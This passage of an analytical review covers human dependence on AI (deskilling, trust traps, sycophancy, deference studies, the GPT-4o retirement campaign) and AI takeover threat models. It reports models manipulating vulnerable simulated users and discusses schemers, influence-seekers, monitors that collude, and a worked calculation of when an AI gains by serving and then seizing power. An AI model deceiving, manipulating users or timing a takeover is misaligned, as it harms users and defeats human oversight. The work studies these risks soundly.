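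The decline can look like progress for a long time, because someone less skilled than the AI gets better results immediately by delegating and may notice no loss until practice would have taken them past the AI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because everyone in the model who practises without it eventually becomes perfect.

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a more capable AI makes the low-skill outcome possible from more starting points. A more capable AI also makes that outcome less harmful, since a person who delegates everything to an excellent AI gets excellent results. But the person loses the fallback of doing the work themselves, which matters once the AI is unavailable, becomes expensive or starts giving bad advice. This can happen even if no one flatters the user and the AI has no interest in power.

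### The trust trap

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by three Google DeepMind researchers, models another way that dependence can arise. In the model, everyone has a personal AI assistant. As circumstances change, people do better if their values change too, but each assistant estimates its user's values from the past and draws the user back towards that estimate.

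People in this model use the assistant more when its picture matches the values they hold now. The chance that they use it is

P = exp(−gd²),

where d is the distance between the user's values and the assistant's picture, and g is how much the user minds a mismatch. The formula takes no account of how well either of them fits the world. A user and an assistant can therefore fall out of date together while the user's trust stays high, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap.

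The model's equations show the problem clearly when circumstances change steadily and a single user has no friends to learn from. With the default settings, a user whom the assistant did not influence would be 20 time steps behind the world. The default amount of influence doubles the lag to 40 steps, and five times that amount increases it to 120. Yet in all three cases the assistant's picture of the user's values is only 10 steps behind them. The user sees the same close match each time, so has no reason to rely on the assistant less.

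Sudden changes are worse. In one simulation, people under weak influence recovered quickly from a very large shock, while those under strong influence remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily. Sycophancy makes this state harder to escape by hiding any mismatch. For example, if g is 5 and d is 0.5, the user relies on the assistant 29% of the time, but 78% of the time if sycophancy hides four fifths of the effect of the mismatch.

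Oberman's adviser encourages people to rely on it because it benefits when they do, whereas the assistant in the trust trap has nothing to gain, and people rely on it because it resembles them. Oberman holds a person's goals fixed and studies how they lose control, leaving changes in what people want to future work. Tomašev and colleagues concentrate on those changes. Both models are theoretical. The model by Tomašev and colleagues assumes everyone has an assistant and represents values as points in space, and its basic version ignores how capable the assistant is.

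Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should weaken its influence when a user's values no longer suit their circumstances, and update its picture of the user more quickly. In their simulations, this helps users recover from a shock. But the simulated assistant can measure exactly how far a user is from the ideal values, while a real one would have to rely on rough signs. The model also treats every change in society as one that people should adapt to, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people should resist some changes, such as the erosion of human rights. An assistant that had to distinguish between the two kinds of change would be judging which of its users' values were out of date, which would give it a new kind of influence over them.

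## Evidence on how far people defer to AI

Mathematical models can show how reliance on an adviser might grow, but measuring how far people actually defer to AI takes chat logs and experiments. In both, people often follow AI advice readily, including bad advice, though it is harder to establish why.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot every evening how to handle a quarrel with her sister, and does whatever it suggests. She may do this because the advice usually turns out well, because the chatbot takes her side, or because she has stopped asking herself whether the advice is any good. Counting how often she follows the advice would not distinguish these reasons, but seeing how she responds when it changes could. If the advice got worse, she would rely on it less only if she was still judging it by results. If she had come for approval, she would lose interest once the chatbot began to favour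 her sister. If she had stopped checking, she might carry on after either change.

### Signs of deference in chat logs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real conversations. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer website during one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so they had access that outsiders lack, but the company was also partly studying itself. To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations and rated them on a scale from none to severe.

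The ratings covered three ways a conversation might disempower someone. A conversation has reality distortion potential if the user could come away with false beliefs, for example because the model confirms a delusion about a government plot. It has value judgement distortion potential if the user lets the model settle moral questions, such as whether a partner is a bad person. It has action distortion potential if the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values, such as what to write in a breakup message.

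Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate for each of the other two kinds was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

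These figures are better treated as rough magnitudes than as exact rates. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one.

The model misled people more often by confirming what they already believed than by making things up, which was rare. Users sought the confirmation and then built on the model's answer. In the cases of action distortion, users asked what to say to someone they were dating, accepted the model's wording, and came back for the next message. Some of the scripts included how many hours to wait before replying.

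A smaller group treated the model as an authority, most often as an expert or mentor. Some called it "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it "you know better than me". Their deference is closer to the kind that prestige produces than to submission to a dominant party, because the model had no way to harm them and they chose freely to treat it as an authority. Some of the deference was role-play, and the ratings mistakenly included many conversations in which the user was the master and the AI was the servant.

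### Why deference is not the same as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They do not count deference itself as a harm. A patient who takes whatever a good doctor prescribes defers almost completely, and may lose nothing by it. Losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering either, since a sailor who has forgotten how to steer by the stars can still reach her destination with satellite navigation.

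The definition makes sense but is hard to apply, because a transcript rarely shows what the user values. The ratings therefore measure the potential for distortion. A user who lets the model make decisions in many areas of life gets a severe rating for action distortion potential, even if every decision suits that user, so in practice the rating partly measures deference.

The study also misses a lot of deference because it screened out purely technical uses. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and a programmer who accepts every line of code without reading it might not appear in the figures. The study is therefore informative about people who hand over personal decisions, but it doesn't measure how often people defer to AI in general.

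Signs of actual harm were rarer still. About 0.048% of conversations showed a user adopting a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed a user acting against their own values. Some users sent messages the model had written and later said "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably undercounts, because users who regret taking a chatbot's advice have little reason to go back and tell it.

### A rise with no established cause

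Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. To look further back, Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rate rose most sharply shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The new models can't be the whole explanation, because their effect should have appeared almost at once and the increase took several months. People also began to discuss more personal subjects, which carry more risk, but this doesn't fully explain the increase either, because the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot as they got used to it.

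Different people may also have been giving ratings. As models made fewer plain mistakes, users would have had less reason to click thumbs down on broken code, so personal conversations would have made up more of the ratings even if nobody had changed how they used Claude. Sharma and colleagues think several of these causes probably contributed to the rise and do not attribute it to any one of them.

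### Advice that pleases

In the same data, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of each of the three kinds. The thumbs-up rate was also above average when the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief, presumably because the user hadn't noticed. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values, since these users often expressed regret.

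Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in two experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. (Lead author Myra Cheng, a computer scientist, is not the Cheng who studied rank in student groups.) In one experiment, 804 people imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

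In both experiments, people who were told they were right rated their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher on average. They also rated the responses 9% better and trusted the model more. After the live conversations, they were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

These experiments assigned people to models at random, so they can show that approval itself makes people want to come back. They don't measure how much more ordinary flattery does this than honest advice would. The less agreeable model in the live experiment was told to treat the person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most honest friends would be. The 13% is therefore the difference between a supportive model and a critical one, and a balanced model might have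 done nearly as well as the supportive one. The figure also covers only people's intention to return, since no one checked whether they did.

When Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in Science under the same title, they added an experiment in which 801 people read advice labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. The label made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. Flattery seems to work in much the same way whether it comes from a person or an AI, but the 11 models tested endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did.

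Flattery in these experiments earned higher ratings immediately, without the early sacrifice that Oberman's model assumes. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. Extra safety training sometimes helped, but sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

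In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, a milder case from outside the laboratory. The company later partly blamed a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Companies usually train on more than raw user ratings, and Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering reply, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model choose the best answer from increasingly large sets. Disempowering replies did not become much more or less common as the sets grew. So, unlike users' own ratings, this preference model does not favour disempowering replies, but training on it would do little to reduce them.

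### Advice that people do not check

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the year's main experiments on unchecked reliance on AI. It defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. A person using a calculator, by contrast, hands over one step and keeps control of the problem.

In their first experiment, 359 people each solved seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. About two thirds could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, chosen at random. It gave a short, confident explanation either way. People asked it about slightly more than half the puzzles.

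| | Followed the chatbot after asking it | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | | 45.8% |
| Chatbot gave the right answer | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| Chatbot gave the wrong answer | 79.8% | 31.5% |

If people had checked the answers well, the two figures in the middle column would be far apart. The chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

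The chatbot's wrong answers reduced accuracy less than one would expect from the 79.8% figure. People consulted the chatbot on 53% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, so they adopted its mistake on about 42% of those puzzles. But the share of correct answers fell by only 14 percentage points. Most of the people who copied a mistake would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

Shaw and Nave then tested whether people would check more if they had a reason to. In an experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people without payment or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. Because the same people got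 both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show which helped.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people choose to answer a question at all. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

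In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. A later experiment showed the advice automatically, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%. People with AI were also right less often and more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, with no money at stake, correct answers fell from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 30 to 76.

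Financial incentives reduced people's reliance on AI only modestly. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before each question, those with access to AI consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without the incentives. They declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%, but people who faced the same stakes without AI declined 41% of the time.

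Participants could have had good reason to trust the AI if, in their experience, chatbots usually answered such questions correctly. They didn't know that Marcoccia and colleagues had picked questions the AI would fail, and they may have been used to better systems. When the researchers tried three leading models, all of them failed the hardest question but often got the others right. The researchers therefore go a little too far when they argue that, because the tool was unreliable, sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain these results.

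People can be influenced in ways that checking the facts would not prevent. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,912 people read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968, either in Wikipedia's entries or in summaries that GPT-4o had written without any instruction to persuade. Those who read the AI summaries expressed more liberal opinions about the events. The difference was small, roughly that between a moderate view and one leaning slightly liberal.

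Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, says the summaries were accurate and attributes their effect to how they framed the events. He thinks the effect could compound for people who often use chatbots to look things up, but the experiment did not test this. We also can't learn much from the experiment about deference to AI in particular, since the same wording might have influenced people just as much in a printed leaflet.

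### What people gain

Some people know that a chatbot makes mistakes and rely on it anyway. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of 51 daily AI users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, using diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Several of the researchers work at Google. Most participants felt that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives, and this feeling often mattered more to them than accuracy.

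One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had earlier helped her leave a religious cult. A medical student whose chatbot had given him or her a false figure in investment advice said of it, "It isn't supposed to be reliable." People like these expect errors and think the benefits are worth it, which is not quite the same as having stopped checking.

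The benefits are self-reported, and Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling more capable may not lead to lasting or material gains. Some participants shared this worry, including one who had caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. People with unpredictable lives and little support, who used AI for more sensitive matters, reported the largest gains. Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential in conversations with vulnerable users, so the people who feel they gain most from AI may also be most at risk. They may also have fewer alternatives. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), a small study of 55 students, found that those who trusted other people less were more likely to choose AI as a guide.

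There is firmer evidence that people can learn from machines and keep what they learn. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,155 people to earn points by moving through a network. The best strategy, which people tend to avoid, was to accept early losses in order to reach much larger rewards later. Each group had five generations of eight players. From the second generation onwards, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from.

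In 15 groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had already learned the best strategy. The other 15 groups contained only people, and just one of their 600 members discovered it. In the groups that began with machines, 90% of the first learners chose to learn from a machine, without being told which players were machines. People in nine of these groups still used the strategy in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. In each later generation, about 30% to 50% of the people in the mixed groups could also explain the strategy in words.

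This is close to prestige as the information-goods theory describes it. Learners sought out the most skilled player and learned the skill. They no longer needed the machines after that, so their deference did not turn into dependence. Thomas Eisenmann, one of the lead researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) that machine discoveries can empower people if they are comprehensible.

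The conditions were unusually favourable, though, because players could see reliable scores, the strategy was simple enough to copy, and everyone had to play for themselves. By contrast, a chatbot will usually just supply the answer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students using generative AI spent less time on maths problems and retained less knowledge, a decline that calculators and search engines had not caused. The size of the effect depended on supervision and age, which suggests it matters a lot whether someone makes students do the work themselves.

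### Which reasons the data can separate

The effect of pleasing people is the easiest to isolate. Cheng and colleagues varied how much a model approved of its users and found that trust rose with approval. Participants imagined themselves in quarrels where most outside readers had judged the person in their position to be wrong, so they preferred the reply that was worse by that standard. Brinkmann's experiment does about as well at isolating the appeal of being right, because its machines offered no praise or conversation and learners chose them for their scores.

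It is much harder to tell people who have stopped checking for good from people who trust a source because it has usually been right. Checking every answer from a good source wastes time, and someone who sensibly stops doing so will accept its occasional mistakes, just as a careless person would. Shaw and Nave come closest to separating the two groups, because their feedback showed people that the chatbot was often wrong. People then rejected wrong answers about twice as often, which they would not have done if they had stopped checking for good.

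They still accepted 58% of the wrong answers, but even this doesn't prove carelessness, because anyone who can't solve the puzzle does better by trusting a chatbot that is right half the time than by guessing. To identify carelessness, an experiment would have to use mistakes that participants had shown they could spot on their own.

Outside the laboratory, people rarely get feedback that clear. The woman who asks about her sister never finds out how the quarrel would have gone if she had ignored the advice. Chat logs also can't show why she followed it. She may give the chatbot a thumbs up because the advice was good, because she liked hearing it, or without having thought about it. Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, and they recommend interviewing users and following them across many conversations.

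## How useful systems become hard to remove and when they might turn to force

AI developers train many versions of a model and release only a few. They keep the ones that test well and please customers, and they build later models from what worked. Over many releases, this can spread a tendency that no person or model planned.

Suppose 1% of a developer's models have a habit that makes users a little more reluctant to part with them, such as asking how yesterday's job interview went. If the developer is 10% more likely to keep a model with the habit, the ratio of models with it to models without it grows by 10% each generation. More than half the models have the habit after 49 generations, or after 12 if the developer is 50% more likely to keep them. The habit may well be a good one, but it would spread just as fast if it were bad for the users who liked it.

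Boudry expects breeders to get what they want, but they can select only on behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that models that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different results once deployed. It also admits that selection doesn't predict what a system might conclude when it reflects on its own motives. As long as developers withdraw models that don't write good code, a model that cares about good code and one that only wants to stay in use will both write it.

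### Influence-seekers

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares several motives that could each produce excellent behaviour in training. A reward-seeker wants a high score on its current task. An influence-seeker wants its own pattern of thinking to keep shaping what the AI does, and will give up a high score to stay in place. A schemer wants to stay in use because that would help it reach a later goal.

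Of these, only the schemer wants influence purely as a means. The difference matters little while people can still withdraw the model, because schemers and influence-seekers have the same reason to look trustworthy. Redwood Research suggests that a schemer could turn into an influence-seeker if training gradually removed its unused reasoning about a later goal.

One proposed test would expose many reward-seekers. Developers give an AI control of its own training in an isolated container, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that believed them would do so even if it knew they would then refuse to release it, whereas an influence-seeker would leave the reward alone to protect its chance of release.

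The test can backfire if developers train against the results. Suppose there are 100 candidate models, of which 60 want what the developer wants, 30 are reward-seekers and 10 are influence-seekers. The test catches 27 of the reward-seekers. If the developer discards those 27, the share of models with unwanted motives falls from 40% to 18%. If the developer retrains them instead, and a third learn to hide, the number of influence-seekers rises from 10 to 19, and the test may no longer catch anything.

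Discarding models is expensive, though, and a new batch may have the same faults. Redwood Research says a developer in this position must choose between releasing a visibly misaligned model, training harder against the warning signs, and losing the race to competitors. It expects some to train against the signs. Such training also makes good test results harder to interpret, as with the newer Claude models that attacked less in AISI's scenarios but more often suspected they were being tested.

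Redwood Research thinks influence-seekers would be at high risk of seizing power once they could do it confidently, since nobody can withdraw a system that has total power. This half of its account is less well supported than the other. Redwood Research describes an influence-seeker as caring mostly about the period over which developers are choosing, which might be a single release, and taking over the world is a lot of trouble for such a short-term goal. It argues that a model whose short-term wants are already met might give more weight to weak long-term ones, and that the model's motives might change as it reflected on them. Both are possible, but Redwood Research offers no example of an actual influence-seeker, although it does see signs of reward-seeking in current models.

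### Losing control when no system seeks power

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI seeking power. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire, which gives those in charge a reason to treat them tolerably. If AI does most of this work, companies and governments can neglect people with much less risk to themselves.

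Oil states are a partial precedent. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens' work, and often listens to them less. Citizens can lose influence this way even though the source of revenue isn't seeking power.

Each step towards disempowerment might look sensible to the person taking it. A ministry uses an AI to process benefit claims because it shortens the queue, and a company replaces its purchasing staff with AI because its competitors have. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. For example, companies that grow rich through automation can lobby for laws that favour more of it, while voters who rely on AI for news and analysis may find it harder to organise against those laws.

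Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment. People who hand over decisions may still have the right to take them back, other systems to use, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On their definition, disempowerment is permanent only when people have lost both their influence over the long-term future and every realistic means of restoring it. A forecast that AI will do nearly all the work therefore doesn't by itself establish Kulveit's conclusion. People must also lose the ability to reverse the arrangement, most likely because reversing it has become too expensive.

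### How dependence raises the cost of removal

Suppose a hospital lets an AI schedule its operations. In the first month, the staff could go back to the old system over a weekend. Ten years later, the people who knew that system have retired, other software relies on the AI's output, and the hospital has taken on more patients than anyone could schedule by hand. If doing without the AI would cost £2 million, the hospital has reason to put up with any fault that costs less than that.

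The same £2 million is how much someone could extract by threatening to stop the service. The supplier could do this by raising its price, and an AI that controlled the schedule could do it too. The AI would have gained the power to withhold a benefit, which Chen Zeng and colleagues described among people, through ten years of good work and without weapons or allies.

A useful system can be hard to remove even when others are available. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, argues that a second model is a real alternative only if people can bring their established ways of working to it. Wu cites earlier research on online platforms, which found that customers who cannot take their data with them lose bargaining power when prices or services change.

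Competition also makes AI harder to give up, because a hospital or country that does so alone may fall behind the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls careful integration of AI into military command and control "increasingly essential" to a country's strength. If this is right, armies will be among the institutions that find AI hardest to remove.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

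OpenAI faced a small version of this problem with GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that only paying users regained access.

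Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13% showed practical dependence, such as having built work around the model's quirks. About 27% showed personal attachment, and some posts showed both. One user wrote that losing the model without notice was "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence about the campaigners than about GPT-4o's users in general.

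Some people in Lai's sample had lost a working tool, so *Empathy Is Not What Changed* goes too far when it interprets the campaign as grief and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". Wu studied 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and also found users questioning whether the replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI had made its decisions reasonably.

OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o succeeded. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, though the share must have been higher among those who were able to choose it. Some business and education customers could use it inside their own custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

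Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported that OpenAI would shut down the earliest version on 23 October. It also reported that campaigners were by then asking OpenAI to publish the trained model so that they could run it themselves. One compared this to asking for the finished dish without the recipe. OpenAI has since scheduled the two remaining dated versions of the main model for shutdown on 14 January 2027.

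The campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. It may have done more to preserve the model's personality than to keep the model available, since OpenAI says the feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A trait that had made people fight for GPT-4o passed, in some form, to its successors. OpenAI did this deliberately, but GPT-4o did not have to plan anything.

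VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports an argument that users' campaign to keep GPT-4o was itself evidence of a safety problem, because the model had catered to their preferences so well that they resisted its retirement. This is plausible, especially since OpenAI had already had to make the model less flattering. But customers also protest when a company discontinues a good pair of boots, and a campaign looks much the same whether the product exploited people or served them well.

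OpenAI was always able to switch GPT-4o off. Removing it meant angering some customers, but fewer of them as OpenAI improved the replacement and people moved over. A hospital or an army that relied on an AI system might find it harder to wait six months and try again to remove it.

### Christiano's scenario

In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described how dependence on useful systems could end in a sudden loss of control. He used "influence-seeking" for any pattern that tends to expand its own influence, and compared such patterns to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. He argued that training would not remove them, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence.

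Early in his story, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless. They earn money for their owners, and they give reasonable-sounding policy advice so that more people will consult them. Now and then one misbehaves badly, as when an automated company disappears with its customers' money or a law-enforcement system resists attempts to shut it down.

People generally understand the danger in this story, but they can't agree how serious it is, and a remedy would be expensive. They deal with each small failure as it comes. Christiano adds that if they do this well, they may never have a medium-sized disaster that would persuade them to do more.

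Eventually society depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if a lot of them failed together. Until then, the systems best keep their influence by behaving well, because people can still replace them. After that, they have more to gain from controlling what follows a catastrophe than from continuing to behave well. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few systems go wrong, the disruption pushes others into unfamiliar conditions, and the failures spread.

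The systems in this scenario can have the same goals throughout. Someone who watched them for years and concluded that they were trustworthy would be relying entirely on evidence from conditions in which misbehaving didn't serve those goals.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He thought it very plausible that training would produce them by default, since many goals lead to influence-seeking and the intended goal is a narrow target. But developers change models gradually, so a model might learn roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to gain anything by pretending to have it. In the discussion under the article, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

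### Where force comes in

The researcher Carl Shulman objected in that discussion that Christiano's wording "systematically misleads readers" into thinking that neither people nor machines take over the world by force. He pointed to a Vox article that had taken "influence" to mean social influence, like that of a founder winning over investors. Shulman thought that systems like those Christiano described would control or create the military power that mattered, and would use it to take what humanity had.

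Christiano largely accepted this. He agreed that the word "influence" misled people, that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant, and that robot armies were an important part of the scenario. But he didn't want the scenario to focus on robot armies. He expected control to fail before any such army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to win than a clean war. He also thought a story about armies might make unity look like a solution. He preferred the image of military leaders giving an order and finding that nothing obeys it.

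Shulman replied that AI would end up controlling the means of coercion whichever way it happened, and that people should understand this. In the scenario where generals give orders and nothing happens, they lose their power without a battle, but only because the machines now control the weapons.

Given Shulman's point, only the first part of the scenario counts as prestige rather than dominance, though a reader who takes "influence" to mean persuasion would classify all of it as prestige. The systems gain their position through prestige-like influence, or through manipulation that looks like it, and keep it by force or the evident ability to use force. Another commenter thought even the later stages could rely mainly on persuasion, with people doing most of any fighting. Christiano's article also allows for this, since it mentions bloodless takeovers by legal means or deception.

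### Serving first and seizing later

The one-off threshold for coercion left out the option of waiting, which is what gives Christiano's scenario its shape. Suppose service is worth 1 a round to an AI that values each round at 95% of the one before. Permanent service is then worth

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20.

As in the earlier example where service was worth 20, let a successful seizure of power be worth 100 and the attempt cost 10. A failed attempt ends the service but brings no further penalty. An AI that serves for n rounds and then makes an attempt with a chance p of success can expect

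20(1 − 0.95ⁿ) + 0.95ⁿ(100p − 10).

The first part is the value of the service, and the second is the value of the attempt, discounted for the delay. Suppose also that good service earns the AI more access. Its chance of success then rises by 7 percentage points a round, from 20% to 90% after ten rounds, and stays there.

| Rounds of service before the attempt | Chance of success | Total value |
|---|---|---|
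| 0 | 20% | 10 |
| 5 | 55% | 39 |
| 10 | 90% | 56 |
| 20 | 90% | 42 |
| Never attempts | – | 20 |

For the AI, trying to take power by force immediately is worse than serving forever. Serving for ten rounds and then trying is worth almost three times as much as serving forever, and during those ten rounds the AI behaves exactly like one that will never try.

Rearranging the formula gives

20 + 0.95ⁿ(100p − 30),

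which beats permanent service whenever p is above 0.3. That is the same threshold as for a single choice. Waiting doesn't make the AI any more willing to seize power at a given chance of success. It gives the AI time to reach a chance at which it was willing all along.

How long the AI waits before using force depends on how fast its position is improving. At a 50% chance of success, another round of service is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than about one percentage point. At 90%, the rise has to be more than about three points. In this model, the danger therefore comes when trust stops growing, which people might easily mistake for stability.

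All these numbers are invented, and the model assumes an AI that plans far ahead and knows its chances of success. An AI that overestimated its chances would act too early and probably fail, which would at least warn people.

### Checks that last

People can reverse the result by keeping the AI's chance of success low, but they have to keep it low permanently. If they hold it at 25%, an attempt is never worthwhile. If they hold it there for 50 rounds and then let it rise to 90%, the AI does best to serve for those 50 rounds and then make its attempt. That plan is worth 24.6, which is still more than 20. Temporary checks postpone the attempt and produce a long record of good conduct, which people may then cite as a reason to relax the checks.

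Christiano doubted that checks would last, because they work only while the checkers understand more than the system they are checking. Automated checkers may become influence-seekers too. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* is somewhat more hopeful about using one copy of an AI to monitor another. A reward-seeker would report another copy for a reward, but an influence-seeker might keep quiet, since developers who learned what one copy had done could withdraw them all.

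Replacing models often would limit how far p could rise, because no model would have long to build up a position. But it also makes service worth less to the model, and just before a known retirement date the threshold falls to 0.1, as it did for Salib and Goldstein's AI that expected people to replace it. Regular replacement is safe only if p stays very low and a model cannot help a successor that shares its goals.

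### Rival systems

One commenter on Christiano's article thought that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would police one another. The commenter observed that every world leader could in theory launch a coup on the same day, but that this is unlikely unless they can coordinate and make binding promises. Another commenter replied that this can happen without much coordination, as when many of China's military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century. In the second commenter's view, most leaders today hold back because they would gain little from a coup.

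In the illustration, rivals could lower either the chance of success or the prize. An AI with a 90% chance of success would prefer permanent service if it expected rivals to take more than two thirds of the winnings, leaving it with less than about 33. But rivals also make each system easier to replace. If competition halved the value of service to 0.5 a round, the threshold would fall from 0.3 to 0.2. Rival systems therefore help most when they would resist a seizure of power without making honest work much less rewarding, and they don't help at all if they would join the seizure.

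### A better permitted option

An AI with a 90% chance of success would keep serving if service were worth more than 4 a round. For some systems, that could be easy to arrange. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI's unintended wants to human hunger, which isn't dangerous in itself and takes relatively little to satisfy. Such wants become dangerous when getting around the developers is the best way to satisfy them. A reward-seeker might want only a high number in a file, which developers could provide as long as the AI appeared to cooperate.

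The AI would also have to believe that the arrangement would last. Suppose people offer it 5 a round, which over time is worth 100, as much as it could gain by winning. If it is certain the offer will continue, using force is not worthwhile, however likely it is to succeed. If it thinks there is a 10% chance each round that the offer will end for good, the offer is worth only about 34, and force becomes worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds about 44%.

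Redwood Research calls a version of this problem "outcome enforcement". Even an AI with modest wants might take control if force became a more reliable way to satisfy them than trusting people, who are unpredictable and may be about to build something more powerful. Redwood Research does not think satisfying such wants would keep AI safe indefinitely, and it shares some of the scepticism about whether an AI would conquer the world for a score. A takeover is easier to imagine if people might break their promise to provide the score, since the AI would then be acting more to secure the score than to obtain it.

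### Goals that rule out coercion

The calculation also changes if the AI minds coercing people. At a 90% chance of success, its aversion would have to raise the penalty for an attempt from 10 to more than 70 before it preferred permanent service. A firm rule against coercion would make it prefer service whatever the chance of success. Redwood Research recommends training AIs to have such constraints, including ones against coming to value power, so that their motives are less likely to drift during use.

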